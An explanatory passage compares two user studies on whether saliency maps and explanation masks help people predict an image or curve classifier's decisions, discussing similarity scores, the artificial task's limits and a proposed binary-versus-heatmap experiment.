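The two experiments also test different abilities. Baer and colleagues left the masks on the screen during the test, so participants had to use a mask for each new curve. Colin and colleagues took the maps away, so participants had to remember a general lesson from earlier examples. A lesson like "the model looks at the background" is easy to apply to a new photograph. The peaks in the curves were placed at random, so their locations were hard to carry over from earlier examples, and even someone who knew the rule would have struggled to find a peak without a mask.

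Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps fail on the foxes because they show which part of the image the model used but not what about that part mattered. A map may highlight the ears without showing whether their shape, size or colour decided the answer. To test this, they used a formula to estimate how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes look to people. The higher the estimated similarity, the less the maps tended to help.

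The explanation is plausible, but similarity cannot be the full explanation. The integrated gradients maps for the leaves had a similarity score of 0.411, higher than that of any method on the foxes (0.378 to 0.410), yet they helped significantly. The fully correct heatmaps in the experiment with curves had the same limitation, since they marked the place but didn't show what mattered there. Even with a feature as simple as a peak or valley, 28 of 51 people failed to reach 80%.

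### Limits of the artificial task

Baer and colleagues made their experiment less realistic so that they could control it more closely. Their AI applied one simple rule without error to a single continuous stretch of each curve. Real models combine many inputs, and real saliency methods make mistakes other than shifting a region sideways. They may miss half of the important inputs or give high scores to scattered irrelevant ones. A mask that covers 85% of the right region in this experiment is therefore not equivalent to one that scores 0.85 on another correctness measure.

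Because the AI was always right, a correct mask was also a good guide to the true class. This is no longer true when a model relies on something irrelevant. The husky classifier relied on snow, so a correct mask highlights the snow, and a participant may reject it as wrong because it does not show the animal. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately.

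Every participant saw a mask, so the study can't show how well people would have done with none. Accuracy near 50% could mean that the 55% masks were useless or that they drew attention away from the right place. Results from the control maps in Colin and colleagues' study suggest that uninformative highlighting does little harm on average, though that study used a different task.

The participants were lay people who finished in about 12 minutes. A cardiologist reading a heart trace already knows which shapes are possible causes, so they might find the model's rule from a slightly inaccurate mask, or notice that the mask is wrong. Expertise could also hinder them if the model uses a pattern that no cardiologist would consider.

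The study showed masks only as heatmaps and, unlike the timed CGS-Mask test, did not compare response times between binary and real-valued masks. The materials for that comparison already exist, because each heatmap began as a binary mask. At each level of correctness, an experimenter could show half of the participants the original binary mask and the other half the noisy heatmap, and record both speed and accuracy. If people answered faster with the binary masks but predicted no better, the binary masks would be easier to read without giving a better understanding. If a binary mask in the wrong place misled more people than a noisy heatmap in the same place, being easier to read would make an incorrect mask more harmful.
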